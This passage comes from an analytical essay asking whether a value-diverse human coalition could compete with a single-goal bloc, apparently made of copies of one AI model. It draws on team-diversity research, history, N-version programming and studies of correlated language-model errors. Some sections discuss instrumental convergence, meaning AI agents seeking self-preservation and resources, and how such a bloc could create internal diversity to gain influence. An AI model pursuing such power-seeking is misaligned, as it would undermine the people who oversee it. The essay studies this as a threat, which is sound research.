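| Has the same aim but expects the flood to be 2 metres higher | 1 + 2² = 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Has the same beliefs but wants a barrier 2 metres higher than the flood | 1 + 2² = 5 | 2² = 4 | 1 |

The adviser who disagrees about the facts has five times as much to gain from the study as the one who agrees about everything, because they expect it to change the council's mind. The adviser with different values gains no more than the one who agrees. They want a higher barrier, but they have no reason to expect the study to make the council build one. In general, a difference of d metres in beliefs adds d² to the gain from a study, while the same difference in aims adds d² to the loss both with and without the study, which leaves the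 gain unchanged.

If advisers can hide their results, a difference in values may also encourage them to look for evidence. When an adviser known to want a high barrier reports nothing, the council may suspect that the adviser found evidence for a low one. This suspicion gives the adviser a reason to find something to show. But the adviser will also hide evidence for a low barrier, so the council learns less from what the adviser finds.

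### Assumptions that everyone shares

In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), Helen Longino points out that evidence supports a theory only in combination with background assumptions, and that people who all share an assumption may not notice they are making it. Even a group whose members are completely devoted to the same goal could have this problem, whereas the arguments about credit, effort and bias mostly concern people who put private interests or pet projects ahead of the group's success.

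One of her examples is the study of human evolution. Researchers who assumed that male hunting drove the development of tools interpreted chipped stones as hunting equipment. Others suggested that women had developed tools for gathering and preparing food, and interpreted the same kind of stones as tools for that work. Researchers couldn't settle the question from the stones alone, but the second account made the assumption behind the first visible.

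Longino sets four conditions for this kind of criticism to improve a community's knowledge. The community needs recognised places for criticism, and its members must respond to what critics say. They need some shared standards, so that critics can give reasons others recognise. They must also treat qualified people as intellectual equals, so that powerful members can't simply ignore the rest. The need for shared standards limits how much members can differ, much as Gaus's chains depend on neighbours who have something in common.

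A critic has to doubt an assumption that the others take for granted. People with different values may be more likely to doubt it, but so may people with a different education or someone hired to look for mistakes. Longino's argument supports value diversity to the extent that some assumptions feel obvious because of what people want. For example, a group that hopes a technology will succeed may accept weaker evidence that it is safe.

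Values might also bias members' estimates in opposite directions, so that their errors partly cancel. But the biases can point the same way, as when Democrats and Republicans both overestimated unemployment.

### The same means for different ends

A more general objection to the third premise comes from the theory of advanced AI. Steve Omohundro, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), argued that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same intermediate goals. Bostrom called this the instrumental convergence thesis. His examples include staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving one's technology and acquiring resources, which are useful for almost any purpose.

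In a contest for influence, someone who wants to restore salmon rivers and someone who wants to build cathedrals would both benefit now from money, allies, computing hardware and protection against attack. If they know the same facts and have the same skills, they may choose the same strategy for getting these things. The strategy-stealing assumption similarly treats flexible influence as useful to everyone, whatever they want.

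The instrumental convergence thesis may be weaker than it looks. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to show that agents with randomly selected desires would tend to leave less to chance, preserve their desires and keep more options open for later. He did not find a general tendency towards the other goals on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources. But this is only limited reason to expect different strategies within a value-diverse coalition, because its members have already decided to cooperate to gain or defend influence, and so have more in common than agents with random desires.

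People who seek the same resources may still use different methods to get them. One person may earn money by fishing and another by practising law. But if they do so because one knows boats and the other knows contracts, the variety comes from their skills. One could therefore object that different final goals add little variety among people with the same skills, knowledge and starting positions.

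The same convergence would help the coalition search together. If all the members judge a strategy by how much influence it brings, they share a standard, which the farmer, the angler and the taxpayer lacked, and each can build on what the others find. But the more closely their rankings agree, the less variety their values contribute. If their values lead them to rank strategies differently, the coalition gets more variety, but some members may reject discoveries that others consider improvements.

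A coalition could avoid this trade-off if values affected where its members looked but not how they judged what they found. The angler would explore the river and the farmer the fields, and both would accept whichever discovery gave the coalition the most influence. Members would have to support, or at least not obstruct, strategies they dislike.

### What values still change

Agents who all want resources may still refuse to use certain methods to get them. Suppose ten members agree that a strategy based on mass surveillance has a 70% chance of success, and that the best alternative has a 40% chance, independent of whether surveillance works. If all ten care only about winning, they may all choose surveillance. If three refuse on principle and pursue the alternative, the chance that at least one strategy works is 1 − 0.3 × 0.6, or 82%.

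That gain depends on seven members being enough for the first strategy and three being enough for the second. If surveillance needs at least eight members, the objectors have prevented it from working, and the coalition's chance falls to 40%. A group without moral objections could also have sent three members to try the alternative. Refusing a method never gives anyone a new option, so it improves the search only when the group would otherwise have put too much effort into one strategy.

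Values also affect what people learn before they choose a strategy. An angler who tests the river to protect the salmon might discover a chemical leak that also threatens the town's drinking water, while ten farmers who watch only their fields could all miss it. This is the strongest reply to the instrumental convergence thesis, because the angler finds something that matters to everyone while looking after something only the angler values. The reply holds when the things members care about are connected to dangers or opportunities they share, and when the others believe the warning. The farmers may doubt it if they suspect that the angler would report a leak whether or not there was one.

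Coalition members may notice the same risk but disagree about how serious it is. For example, they may agree that a new technology has a 1% chance of destroying a wetland but disagree about whether to use it. If the wetland doesn't affect the contest with the bloc, the concern of an angler who values it will slow the coalition without making its strategy any safer for the other members.

The benefit of value diversity therefore depends on how much it changes the correlation between members' efforts. Suppose that ten people's strategies have a correlation of 0.8 and that differences in values reduce it to 0.7. By the formula for the best of many tries, the expected best strategy improves by about 0.15 standard deviations. For judgements, the same reduction means that a group of any size can be worth at most 1.43 independent judges, up from 1.25. The improvement in the best strategy is lost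 if the average strategy worsens by more than that improvement, which could happen if several members refused to use the coalition's most effective methods.

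## What happens when human groups and states differ in values?

Models can show how differences in values might help or hurt a group, but not which effect is usually larger. Most of the evidence on that comes from work teams, because researchers can measure and compare their performance. Some comes from Wikipedia editors and fund managers with opposing politics, and from the history of divided and unified states.

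### Teams at work

In *Why Differences Make a Difference* (1999), Karen Jehn, Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale studied 92 work groups at a household-moving company and tried to separate the effects of value diversity from those of other differences. They distinguished it from informational diversity (differences in education and experience) and social category diversity (differences such as age and sex). They defined value diversity as disagreement about what the group's real task or goal should be, and measured it by surveying employees.

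Groups with more informational diversity performed better, partly because their members argued more about how to do the work. The benefit was greater when members had similar values. Members of groups with more diverse values were less satisfied, less committed and less inclined to stay. Stanford Graduate School of Business (1999), in an account of the research, describes differences in goals and values as potentially the most damaging kind of diversity, because they cause both kinds of conflict the researchers studied.

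If this holds more widely, value diversity could reduce what a coalition gains from its cognitive diversity. The coalition might know more than a bloc but use less of its knowledge. However, the study covers only one company and relies on employees' own reports about their groups. Employees whose group was already doing badly may have concluded that their colleagues wanted something different.

Much broader evidence comes from Wallrich, Opara and colleagues (2024), in *The relationship between team diversity and team performance*, a meta-analysis, which is a statistical summary of many studies. They searched in 13 languages and collected 2,638 correlations from 615 reports. Diverse teams performed better on average, but only slightly:

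| Kind of diversity | Number of correlations | Average correlation with performance | Range containing about 80% of true correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All kinds | 2,638 | 0.024 | −0.17 to 0.22 |
| Demographic, such as age and gender | 1,105 | 0.014 | −0.18 to 0.21 |
| Job-related, such as function and time in the job | 786 | 0.042 | −0.15 to 0.23 |
| "Cognitive", such as education, personality and values | 747 | 0.020 | −0.17 to 0.21 |

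If diversity and performance are both normally distributed, a correlation of 0.024 means a team with above-average diversity has a 50.8% chance of performing above average. The correlation varies widely around this average, though. At the top of its range for all kinds of diversity, the chance would be about 57%, and at the bottom about 45%.

Wallrich and colleagues' "cognitive" category mixes value diversity with cognitive diversity, so its average is a poor measure of either. When they looked at values separately, they found no significant link with performance, and they could rule out an average correlation as large as 0.1 in either direction. Differences in academic degree, job function and nationality had small but significant positive links. They suggest that these differences bring distinct bodies of knowledge into a team, whereas differences in values, age or ethnicity have more to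 do with social identity. They acknowledge that the small positive links for gender and time in the job don't quite fit this explanation.

Diversity mattered somewhat more when teams had to come up with something new. The average correlation was 0.058 for research and development teams and 0.020 for others. It was also higher for results that explicitly involved creativity or innovation. *Team Creativity/Innovation in Culturally Diverse Teams*, another meta-analysis, found that diversity and creativity went together when members worked in the same place or on tasks where they depended on one another, but were unrelated when members worked apart or on independent tasks. A coalition spread around the world might therefore miss some of the benefit.

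Most of the studies behind these averages measured correlation, not causation. About 43% of the correlations in Wallrich and colleagues' data concern top management teams, and relatively few concern values. Studies designed to test a link between diversity and performance also found stronger links than studies that recorded diversity for some other reason, so reading only the first kind makes the link seem stronger than it is.

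### Where the losses appear

A correlation near zero could mean that value diversity has little effect, or that its benefits and costs are both large and roughly cancel. Triana, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *The Relationship Between Team Deep‐Level Diversity and Team Performance*, looked at the steps in between. "Deep-level" diversity means differences in personality, values or culture. Across 93 correlations covering 7,781 teams, its link with performance was −0.01. But differences in values had clear links with how teams worked together:

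| Differences in | Trust, cohesion and similar attitudes | Communication, coordination and helping | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values | −0.12 | −0.33 | 0.19 |
| Personality | −0.07 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Culture | −0.03 | 0.03 | 0.29 |

These figures include a correction for measurement error. The largest, −0.33, comes from 17 correlations covering 1,318 teams, while the figure for values and conflict comes from only seven correlations and 395 teams.

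Triana and colleagues also found that better communication and coordination correlated with performance at 0.36. If that relationship is causal, worse coordination alone should give value diversity a correlation of −0.33 × 0.36, or about −0.12, with performance. Wallrich and colleagues found a correlation much closer to zero, so value diversity might have an unmeasured benefit that roughly offsets the harm from worse coordination. But the two meta-analyses used different sets of studies, and team members who are unhappy with their colleagues may rate both their colleagues' values and cooperation poorly, which would make the coordination loss look larger than it is.

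The losses were larger in some settings that resemble a contest over AI. For deep-level diversity as a whole, the link with communication and coordination was −0.37 in executive teams and −0.03 in other teams. It was −0.18 for complex tasks and −0.01 for simple ones. Triana and colleagues had expected executives to cope better. But Wallrich and colleagues found that complex tasks made the link with performance slightly more positive for job-related diversity and for their mixed "cognitive" category. Both results could be true if complex tasks benefit from different knowledge but also require closer cooperation, which differences in values make harder.

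Differences in values may be particularly harmful to young companies, since they have few established procedures. *Unpacking our Differences* (2025) proposes that differences in goals and personality harm a new venture's early prospects more than differences in ethnicity, gender or age do. A coalition that formed quickly in response to a bloc would resemble a new venture in some ways.

### Many goals or two camps

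Two groups can both be called diverse and have little in common with each other. In *What's the Difference?* (2007), the management researchers David Harrison and Katherine Klein distinguish three kinds of diversity. Variety is difference in kind, as when a team includes an engineer, a lawyer and a biologist. Separation is distance between positions on a single scale, such as how much of a town's budget should go to protecting salmon. Disparity is inequality in something people value, such as pay or power.

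Each kind calls for its own measure. A common measure of variety is the Blau index, which is the chance that two members picked at random, with the same person allowed to come up twice, belong to different categories. A common measure of separation is the standard deviation. Take two six-person councils whose members say, on a scale from 0 to 10, how much priority salmon should get, and treat each answer as its own category:

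| Members' answers | Variety (Blau index) | Separation (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 0.83 | 3.4 |
| 0, 0, 0, 10, 10, 10 | 0.50 | 5.0 |

The second council has less variety and more separation. Harrison and Klein expect variety to help teams solve problems and separation to cause conflict. Gaus's chains of overlapping communities also require people in the middle to carry ideas between the camps, and the second council has none.

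Members of a coalition can have different goals that are compatible or goals that conflict. If one member wants cathedrals, another wants salmon and a third wants a cure for malaria, each can support the others' projects in exchange for help with their own. If one wants to dam a river and another wants it left undammed, a gain for one is a loss for the other. The number of different goals in a coalition may therefore matter less than how directly they conflict.

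The evidence for this distinction is thin. Wallrich and colleagues expected diversity to have a better effect when researchers measured it as variety, but found no significant difference. The test was weak because researchers nearly always measure a given characteristic the same way. For time in the job, one of the few exceptions, the correlation with performance was 0.092 for variety and 0.027 for separation, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Wallrich and colleagues also cite a 2015 Chinese-language meta-analysis of 137 studies on demographic diversity, which found a correlation of 0.07 for variety and no significant link for separation.

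Another possibility is that performance peaks at moderate diversity. Many researchers have proposed this, but Wallrich and colleagues found only 33 English-language reports, out of 534, that had tested for any kind of curve. Only one of those had properly checked whether performance fell beyond a certain point. We therefore can't tell from these studies how much value diversity would be too much.

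### Politically mixed teams

Political differences are closer to differences in values than most workplace differences are, though they also include many disagreements about facts. Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2017, *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds*) studied the editors of more than 230,000 English-language Wikipedia articles on politics, social issues and science. They scored each editor from −1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative) by whether the editor had written more for articles about American liberalism or conservatism. They defined an article's "polarisation" as the variance of its editors' scores, which measures separation (how far apart the editors were) rather than variety.

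The researchers used software to sort the articles into six quality grades based on their content. Polarised teams produced better articles in all three subjects, even after the researchers controlled for factors such as length, number of edits, number of editors and the editors' experience. A one-unit increase in polarisation multiplied the odds of a higher grade by about 18.6 for political articles, 2.1 for social issues and 1.9 for science.

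The figure of 18.6 is for a one-unit increase in variance, which means going from complete agreement to the greatest possible division. On a scale from −1 to +1, the variance can't exceed 1, and it reaches 1 only when half the editors are at each extreme. The variance among all editors of political articles was only 0.04. If the statistical model holds across the whole range, an increase of 0.04 would still raise the odds of a higher grade, but only by about 12% for political articles and about 3% for the other two subjects.

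The measure of politics is also rough. Shi and colleagues invited 500 editors to take a survey and received 118 replies. Among the 28 respondents they could use for the comparison, the correlation between an editor's score and stated party was 0.35. An editor might also write about conservatism to criticise it.

No one assigned the editors to teams, either. Articles that were already good may have attracted people from both sides, and editors who couldn't stand working with their opponents could leave. The teams that Shi and colleagues observed may therefore be the ones that could cooperate. A coalition that needs all its members can less easily let incompatible ones leave.

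The pages where editors discuss their work give some idea of how polarised teams managed. Their debates were longer but less heated. The most polarised third of teams used a vocabulary that was 23.4% more diverse than that of the least polarised third, but covered a range of topics that was 5.6% narrower. They also appealed more often to Wikipedia's policies and guidelines, such as the rule that articles must take a neutral point of view. These rules gave opponents a way to settle an argument when neither could persuade the other.

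Two other editions of Wikipedia suggest how much such rules matter. For most of the 2010s, a small group of administrators controlled the Croatian edition, introduced far-right bias and blocked editors who objected. The Serbian edition, which was similar in size and age and faced similar pressures, avoided this. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023) compares the two using interviews, and treats the political division among Serbian editors as one of that edition's strengths. But the Croatian community had also been less open to newcomers in positions of authority and relied more on personal relationships than on formal procedures. Two cases are too few to show how much of the Serbian edition's protection came from mixed politics and how much from better institutions.

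The Croatian case is useful because the threat was a small group with a shared aim, which studies of diversity rarely include. It suggests that disagreement can protect a community by making it harder for one faction to take over unnoticed. That helps the community survive, but it doesn't necessarily make it better at beating an outside rival.

There is similar evidence from finance. In *Identity, Diversity, and Team Performance*, Richard Evans, Melissa Porras Prado, Emanuele Rizzo and Rafael Zambrana inferred the politics of American mutual fund managers from their campaign donations and found that politically mixed teams outperformed uniform ones. A fund's returns are easier to interpret than an article's grade because they don't depend on software to judge quality.

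But mutual fund managers with opposing politics share the professional goal of earning good returns. A liberal and a conservative might follow different news and have different hunches about which companies will do well, yet they can agree afterwards about which investment made more money. The angler and the farmer could agree in the same way if both judged discoveries by the influence they brought. Fund managers can agree because the fund limits their work together to a goal they already share.

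Wikipedia editors also don't have to agree about who is right, because an article can describe both sides of a dispute. A coalition often has to choose one option, as a town does when it decides whether to dam a river. The Wikipedia result is more relevant the more a coalition's task resembles writing an article, as it does when assessing a rival's strength.

### Divided Europe and unified China

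Some historians think that Europe's political division helped it to innovate. Europe has contained many independent states for most of the past fifteen centuries, while a single ruler has governed most of China for much of that time. In *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), Jared Diamond contrasts China's great ocean voyages with Columbus's expedition. The Chinese court ended its voyages in the 1430s, and no other Chinese ruler could continue them. When the king of Portugal refused to support Columbus, Columbus could seek support in Spain.

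If each ruler has a 20% chance of backing a good project and five rulers decide independently, the chance that at least one backs it is 67%. With a single emperor, it stays at 20%. The rulers have to decide separately for this to work, but they can share the same values. The rulers of Portugal and Spain both wanted trade, gold and prestige, and Columbus benefited because one could back him after the other had refused.

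Europe's states also had much in common. Joel Mokyr's *A Culture of Growth* (2016) emphasises that European scholars belonged to one intellectual community, writing to each other across borders and competing for reputation among the same peers. A ruler who banned a book could seldom stop people elsewhere from printing it, and an author in trouble could move abroad. On this account, Europe gained from having many rulers and one market for ideas. Without a shared intellectual community, political division might have produced small societies that learned little from each other.

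*Unified China and Divided Europe* (2018), by Chiu Yu Ko, Mark Koyama and Tuan-Hwee Sng, explains why China unified while Europe stayed divided. China faced a severe threat from one direction, the steppe to its north, which encouraged unity. Europe faced weaker threats from several directions, which would have been hard to meet from a single distant capital. Once unified, China could tax less, so its population grew faster than Europe's in peacetime. But unity also left China more vulnerable to occasional disasters, in which its population fell sharply.

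This supports the idea that division limits the damage from a single failure, but it also points to a case where unity is better. Ten states with a strength of 10 each would fall one after another to an invader with a strength of 60, but together they could stop it. A contest with a powerful single-goal bloc may resemble China's position beside the steppe more than Europe's, because the main danger comes from one source. Early in Christiano's scenario, when the bloc has only 1% of the world's resources, the pressure to unite would be much weaker.

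Historians disagree about how much political division explains Europe's economic lead. In *The Great Divergence* (2000), Kenneth Pomeranz argues that the richest parts of China were about as prosperous as the richest parts of Europe until the late eighteenth century, and that Britain's coal and Europe's access to the Americas largely caused the gap that followed. Europe had been divided for more than a thousand years by then. India was also politically divided for long periods but didn't industrialise first, and China under the Song dynasty was a world leader in technology with a far more centralised government than any in Europe. Division may have helped Europe, but it can't have been enough on its own.

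The German lands lost perhaps a fifth to a third of their population during the Thirty Years' War (1618–1648). Some historians count this kind of conflict among the causes of European innovation, because rulers who feared their neighbours paid for better ships, guns and tax systems. Even if they are right, the people who died in the wars did not benefit from that innovation.

### Rivals and allies

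Europe's competing states were not a coalition, because they had no agreement to share their gains and many of them tried to destroy each other. In *The Formation of National States in Western Europe* (1975), Charles Tilly estimated that Europe had about 500 more or less independent political units in 1500 and about 25 in 1900. Competition may have made Europe as a whole more powerful while eliminating nearly all of the original states, which, like the failed cultures in Hanson's account, did not benefit.

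Wartime alliances are a closer comparison, because their members keep separate aims while fighting a common enemy. The alliances against revolutionary and Napoleonic France had mixed results. Between 1795 and 1807, Prussia, Austria and Russia each made a separate peace with France at least once, leaving their partners to fight on. Each had its own territorial aims, and France could offer terms that suited one ally at the expense of the rest.

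In the Treaty of Chaumont of March 1814, Austria, Britain, Prussia and Russia promised not to negotiate separately with France. Each agreed to keep 150,000 soldiers in the field, and Britain agreed to pay the other three £5 million between them. Their armies entered Paris the same month. But by January 1815 they were quarrelling over Poland and Saxony, and Austria and Britain had signed a secret treaty with defeated France against Prussia and Russia.

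The allies' victory over Napoleon suggests that allies with conflicting aims can hold together long enough to win if they agree on contributions and payments and give up the option of leaving early. It took them two decades and several defeats to reach that agreement, and a coalition facing a fast-growing rival might not have as many chances. The victory doesn't show that their different aims helped, because Napoleon had lost most of an army in Russia in 1812 and was heavily outnumbered by 1814.

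### The paradox of diversity

Diversity seems to have a small average effect in teams and possibly a much larger one across a continent. In *Paradox of Diversity in the Collective Brain*, Schimmelpfennig, Razek and colleagues offer a way to compare such findings. They treat a society as a "collective brain", in which new ideas come mostly from lucky mistakes, small improvements and combinations of existing ideas. The paradox is that diversity provides more ideas to combine but also makes it harder for people to communicate, coordinate and agree on goals.

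A model of specialisation illustrates the trade-off between skill and ease of cooperation. N people have M subjects to learn, and each person has a limited capacity, b. Someone who studies only one subject reaches a skill level of b in it, while someone who divides their time equally among all the subjects reaches only b/M in each. Specialists are more skilled in their subjects, but people who have studied nothing in common find it harder to work together.

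For example, imagine 12 people, 12 subjects and a capacity of 12. If everyone learns a different subject, each reaches level 12, but no two people have any knowledge in common. If everyone learns everything, they all understand each other but only reach level 1. If the subjects are arranged in a circle and each person learns a different set of three neighbouring subjects, each reaches level 4 and shares at least one subject with four of the other eleven people. Any two people could still exchange messages, but the messages might have to pass through others.

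In the model, larger populations can support more specialisation. A small town may have one doctor who has to know a little about everything, while a doctor in New York can spend a whole career on part of the kidney. A large coalition could similarly support many kinds of expertise without becoming impossible to run.

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues include values in their broader definition of cultural diversity, alongside beliefs, behaviours and technologies, but the people in this model differ only in knowledge and all want the same outcome. The remedies for differences in knowledge and in values are not the same. When a chemist and a lawyer can't understand each other, a colleague who knows some chemistry and some law can translate. A translator can also help the farmer understand exactly what the angler wants, but the farmer may then be even more certain of opposing it.

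Schimmelpfennig and colleagues also say that a society needs common goals, as well as a common understanding, for ideas to keep flowing through it. This fits the finding from the moving company, where differences in information were more useful when members had similar values. The two results suggest that a coalition gets the most from its cognitive diversity when its members agree, at least temporarily, on their common goal.

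Diversity can still be worth having if conditions change. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues use the term "cultural evolvability" for a society's ability to adapt to new circumstances. Maintaining it has a drawback, since a society that keeps many traits will always have some that don't suit its present environment. For example, a uniform group might produce 10 units a year under present conditions but only 2 if they change, while a varied group produces 8 either way. The varied group then does better on average only if the chance of a change is above 25%.

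This may be one reason why results from different settings don't match. A team working together for six months is less likely to go through a major change than a society observed over six centuries, so the team has the drawbacks of diversity and may never see the benefits. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues warn that effects can be negative in the short term and positive in the long term, and that findings about organisations may not apply to cities or countries. A contest over AI could last only a few years, like a team's work, but technology might change as much in that time as it once did over centuries. If so, a diverse coalition might benefit sooner than a diverse company normally does.

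### From colleagues to rivals

The value differences in most of these studies are small compared with those between rival final goals. Colleagues who disagree about their team's priorities still share an employer, a legal system and an interest in being paid. Republicans and Democrats who edit an article together both want readers to have an encyclopaedia. None of these people is trying to make the others' aims impossible to achieve.

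One could extrapolate from the teams to more extreme cases. Triana and colleagues' correlation of −0.33 implies that a coalition whose value diversity was three standard deviations above that of the average work team would communicate and coordinate about one standard deviation worse. If coordination affects performance as strongly as in their data, that alone would move an average team down to about the 36th percentile. But no one knows whether the relationship stays linear so far outside the observed range. The coordination loss could grow faster once members begin to see each other as enemies, or members could set up formal rules, as Wikipedia's editors have, and prevent most of it. Any benefit of value diversity would have to be extrapolated too.

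Second, the uniform teams in these studies are not single-goal blocs. Their members may have similar values, but they still compete for promotion, leave unpleasant jobs to one another and look after their own families. A bloc with one goal would avoid much of this friction, so it might coordinate far better than any uniform team of people. The near-zero difference between uniform and diverse teams is therefore weak evidence that a diverse coalition could keep up with a bloc.

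The comparison could also understate how well the coalition would do. People with similar values have had separate upbringings, educations and careers, so even a uniform human team has a lot of cognitive diversity. Copies of one AI model might have much less. If so, a value-diverse coalition of people could have a larger advantage in judgement and search over such a bloc than over a group of like-minded people. We can't tell from these human studies which of the two differences between a bloc and a uniform team matters more.

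Finally, a team that writes an article or manages an investment seldom faces an opponent who wants it to fall apart. A bloc could exploit a coalition's disagreements, as France did when it offered its enemies separate terms. Value diversity that does almost no harm to a peaceful team could therefore do serious harm to a coalition, because the bloc can make a different offer to each member with different aims.

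## Can a bloc with one goal create its own diversity?

A bloc made of copies of one AI model may start with less variety than even a like-minded human team. But the bloc could create the variety it lacks, and would then have the benefits without any conflict over goals. This is the most serious objection to the case for value diversity.

### Variety by assignment

Thompson's ten copies of a house-painting algorithm can paint different walls if someone assigns each copy its own. Suppose there are ten plausible strategies. If ten members each pick one at random, they will try about 6.5 different strategies on average, because some will pick the same one. A bloc that assigns one copy to each strategy will try all ten. A coalition whose members follow their own values might try fewer than if they picked at random, since several members may want the same strategy and perhaps nobody will want the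 dull ones.

A bloc can also vary what its copies know. It can give one team satellite images and another shipping records, and keep the teams apart until each has reached a conclusion. It can fine-tune some copies (train them further on narrower material) to be good at law and others at chemistry. It can appoint critics, who would have no reason to hide what they find, unlike the adviser who wants a higher barrier than the council does. Afterwards, it can move all its resources to whatever worked, without disputes over how to divide the gains, and stop exploring once exploration is no longer worthwhile.

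All this changes what the copies do. That may be enough for search, since different strategies succeed or fail for partly different reasons. But a bloc can assign only the strategies that some copy has thought of, and copies with different jobs may still make the same misjudgments. A bloc's ability to create its own diversity depends largely on whether it can make its copies' errors less correlated.

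### Twenty-seven programs

Software engineers have worked on this problem since at least 1978, the year N-version programming dates from. In this method, several people each write their own version of a program from the same specification, without consulting one another. A computer runs all the versions and uses the output that most of them agree on. If three versions each fail once in a thousand cases, and fail independently, two or more will fail on the same case about three times in a million.

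Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, reported a test of that assumption. Twenty-seven students at two universities wrote programs to decide, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the work, and accepted a program only once it had passed 200 random test cases. They then ran every program on a million more. Six programs never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time.

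If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have led to about 127 cases in which two or more failed together, but there were 1,255. One program failed on 323 cases, and a program from the other university failed on all of them.

Some of the shared faults were subtle. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which isn't true when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. When the researchers asked which parts of the task had been hardest, the programmers gave surprisingly similar answers. The students differed in education and experience, and no doubt in what they wanted from life, but they made mistakes in the same parts of the task because those parts were difficult.

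A large enough vote would still have worked. No more than eight programs ever failed on the same case, so a majority of the 27 was right in all one million cases. A vote of three would have been less safe. If the three had been the two programs that shared 323 failures and one of the six that never failed, there would have been no correct majority in those 323 cases.

The experiment was controversial. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson complained that some advocates of N-version programming had described their work inaccurately. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argued that experiments can't justify assuming that versions fail independently when the software must almost never fail, and that the other arguments for this assumption are too weak to treat it as an axiom.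 *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* also treats the method's value as dependent on how independently the faults show up.

Knight and Leveson concluded that diversity left to chance might not be enough, not that diversity was useless. They pointed out that hardware designers study how components fail together and then change the designs to prevent it. A bloc could do the same. Writing many versions of a program used to be too expensive for most purposes, but AI has made it cheap, and people have started experimenting with it again, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

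### Do different AI models make different mistakes?

If different AI models fail together as the students' programs did, a bloc can't escape its own errors just by adding models from other companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at how often two language models (AI systems that produce text) choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong:

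| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both were wrong | Rate if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, but accuracy mattered more on Helm. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that two models of average accuracy from different companies would agree on about 60% of the questions both got wrong, rising to about 74% if both were one standard deviation more accurate. Sharing a company added only about two percentage points.

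These rates can't be used as ρ, the correlation in the formulas for judgement and search, because they cover only the questions that both models get wrong. Suppose two models are each wrong on 20% of questions. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 4%. They might choose the same wrong answer on all of those, which would make the agreement rate 100% even though there is no correlation between whether one is wrong and whether the other is. If they were instead wrong on exactly the same 20% and picked among three wrong answers at random, the agreement rate would be only 33%, even though the correlation would be 1.

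Models can also agree on wrong answers at a high rate without sharing a flaw. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so even models with nothing in common would agree more often than random guessers. And if the official answer to a question is mistaken, good models will agree on the right answer and be marked wrong. Accurate models make fewer ordinary mistakes, so such questions account for a larger share of their recorded errors. This could explain part of the link between accuracy and agreement, though probably not all of it.

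### When fifteen models vote

Agreement on wrong answers can still change the result of a vote. Suppose six of fifteen models choose the right answer to a question with four options. If the other nine split evenly among the three wrong options, the right answer wins by six votes to three. If eight of the nine choose the same wrong option, that option wins by eight votes to six.

Something like this happened when 15 models answered 305 multiple-choice questions about Colombian law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%.

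Manrique and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that majority voting does not help. The 15 models averaged 74.6% accuracy, and their majority vote beat that average by almost ten points and did better than 11 of the models. If 15 models with that average accuracy had made independent errors, their majority would have been correct about 98% of the time, so correlation between the models' errors removed more than half of the possible gain. Unequal ability also hurt the vote, because the weakest model, with 57.7% accuracy, counted as much as the strongest. A vote among the four best models might have done better.

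At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but 15 people guessing at random among four options would include at least one correct guess 98.7% of the time. The figure is therefore weak evidence of what the models had learned. A bloc would gain from this variety only if it could recognise the right answer when a copy produced it. It often could with a computer program or a mathematical proof, but seldom with a political forecast.

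The models also failed together for reasons other than a shared misconception. Some of the hardest questions referred to documents the researchers hadn't supplied or to recent court rulings, and one question was faulty. Where a document was missing, giving it to all the models would probably have helped more than adding a sixteenth model.

### Fifty answers from one model

A bloc's copies would presumably be more alike than models from different companies. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) studied how much one model's answers vary when people ask it the same question repeatedly. Fifty-three graduate students asked models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family difficult science and mathematics questions, collecting 50 answers each time. Each student wrote their own prompts, so the wording varied.

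In 77% of cases on the science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. For 28% of the questions, every student who asked got a confident wrong answer. Only two or three students asked each question on average, and a few of the official answers may be mistaken, but varying the prompts clearly didn't remove the shared errors. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025 and is well behind current models, so its error rate matters less here than the fact that 50 answers could nearly all agree and still be wrong.

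Two of Ding's other results are more encouraging for a bloc. Telling a smaller model to reason step by step raised its accuracy by nearly seven percentage points and reduced the error rate among its high-agreement answers from 39% to 28%. Ding also shuffled the order of the four answer options. The majority answer stayed the same under every order for only 35% of questions with the smaller model and 56% with GPT-4.1, so much of the apparent confidence had come from an option's position in the list. A bloc that showed each copy the options in a different order would expose this shared bias as disagreement between copies, with almost no extra effort.

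Consulting another company's model may help less than hoped. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three of Anthropic's Claude models on 46 of the science questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 questions and chose the same wrong answer on ten of them. Chance would have produced about five matches, allowing for each model's preference for certain options. The result for the largest Claude model was weaker and could be due to chance. With so few questions, this is only weak evidence, but it agrees with the larger studies.

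### Which differences reduce shared failure

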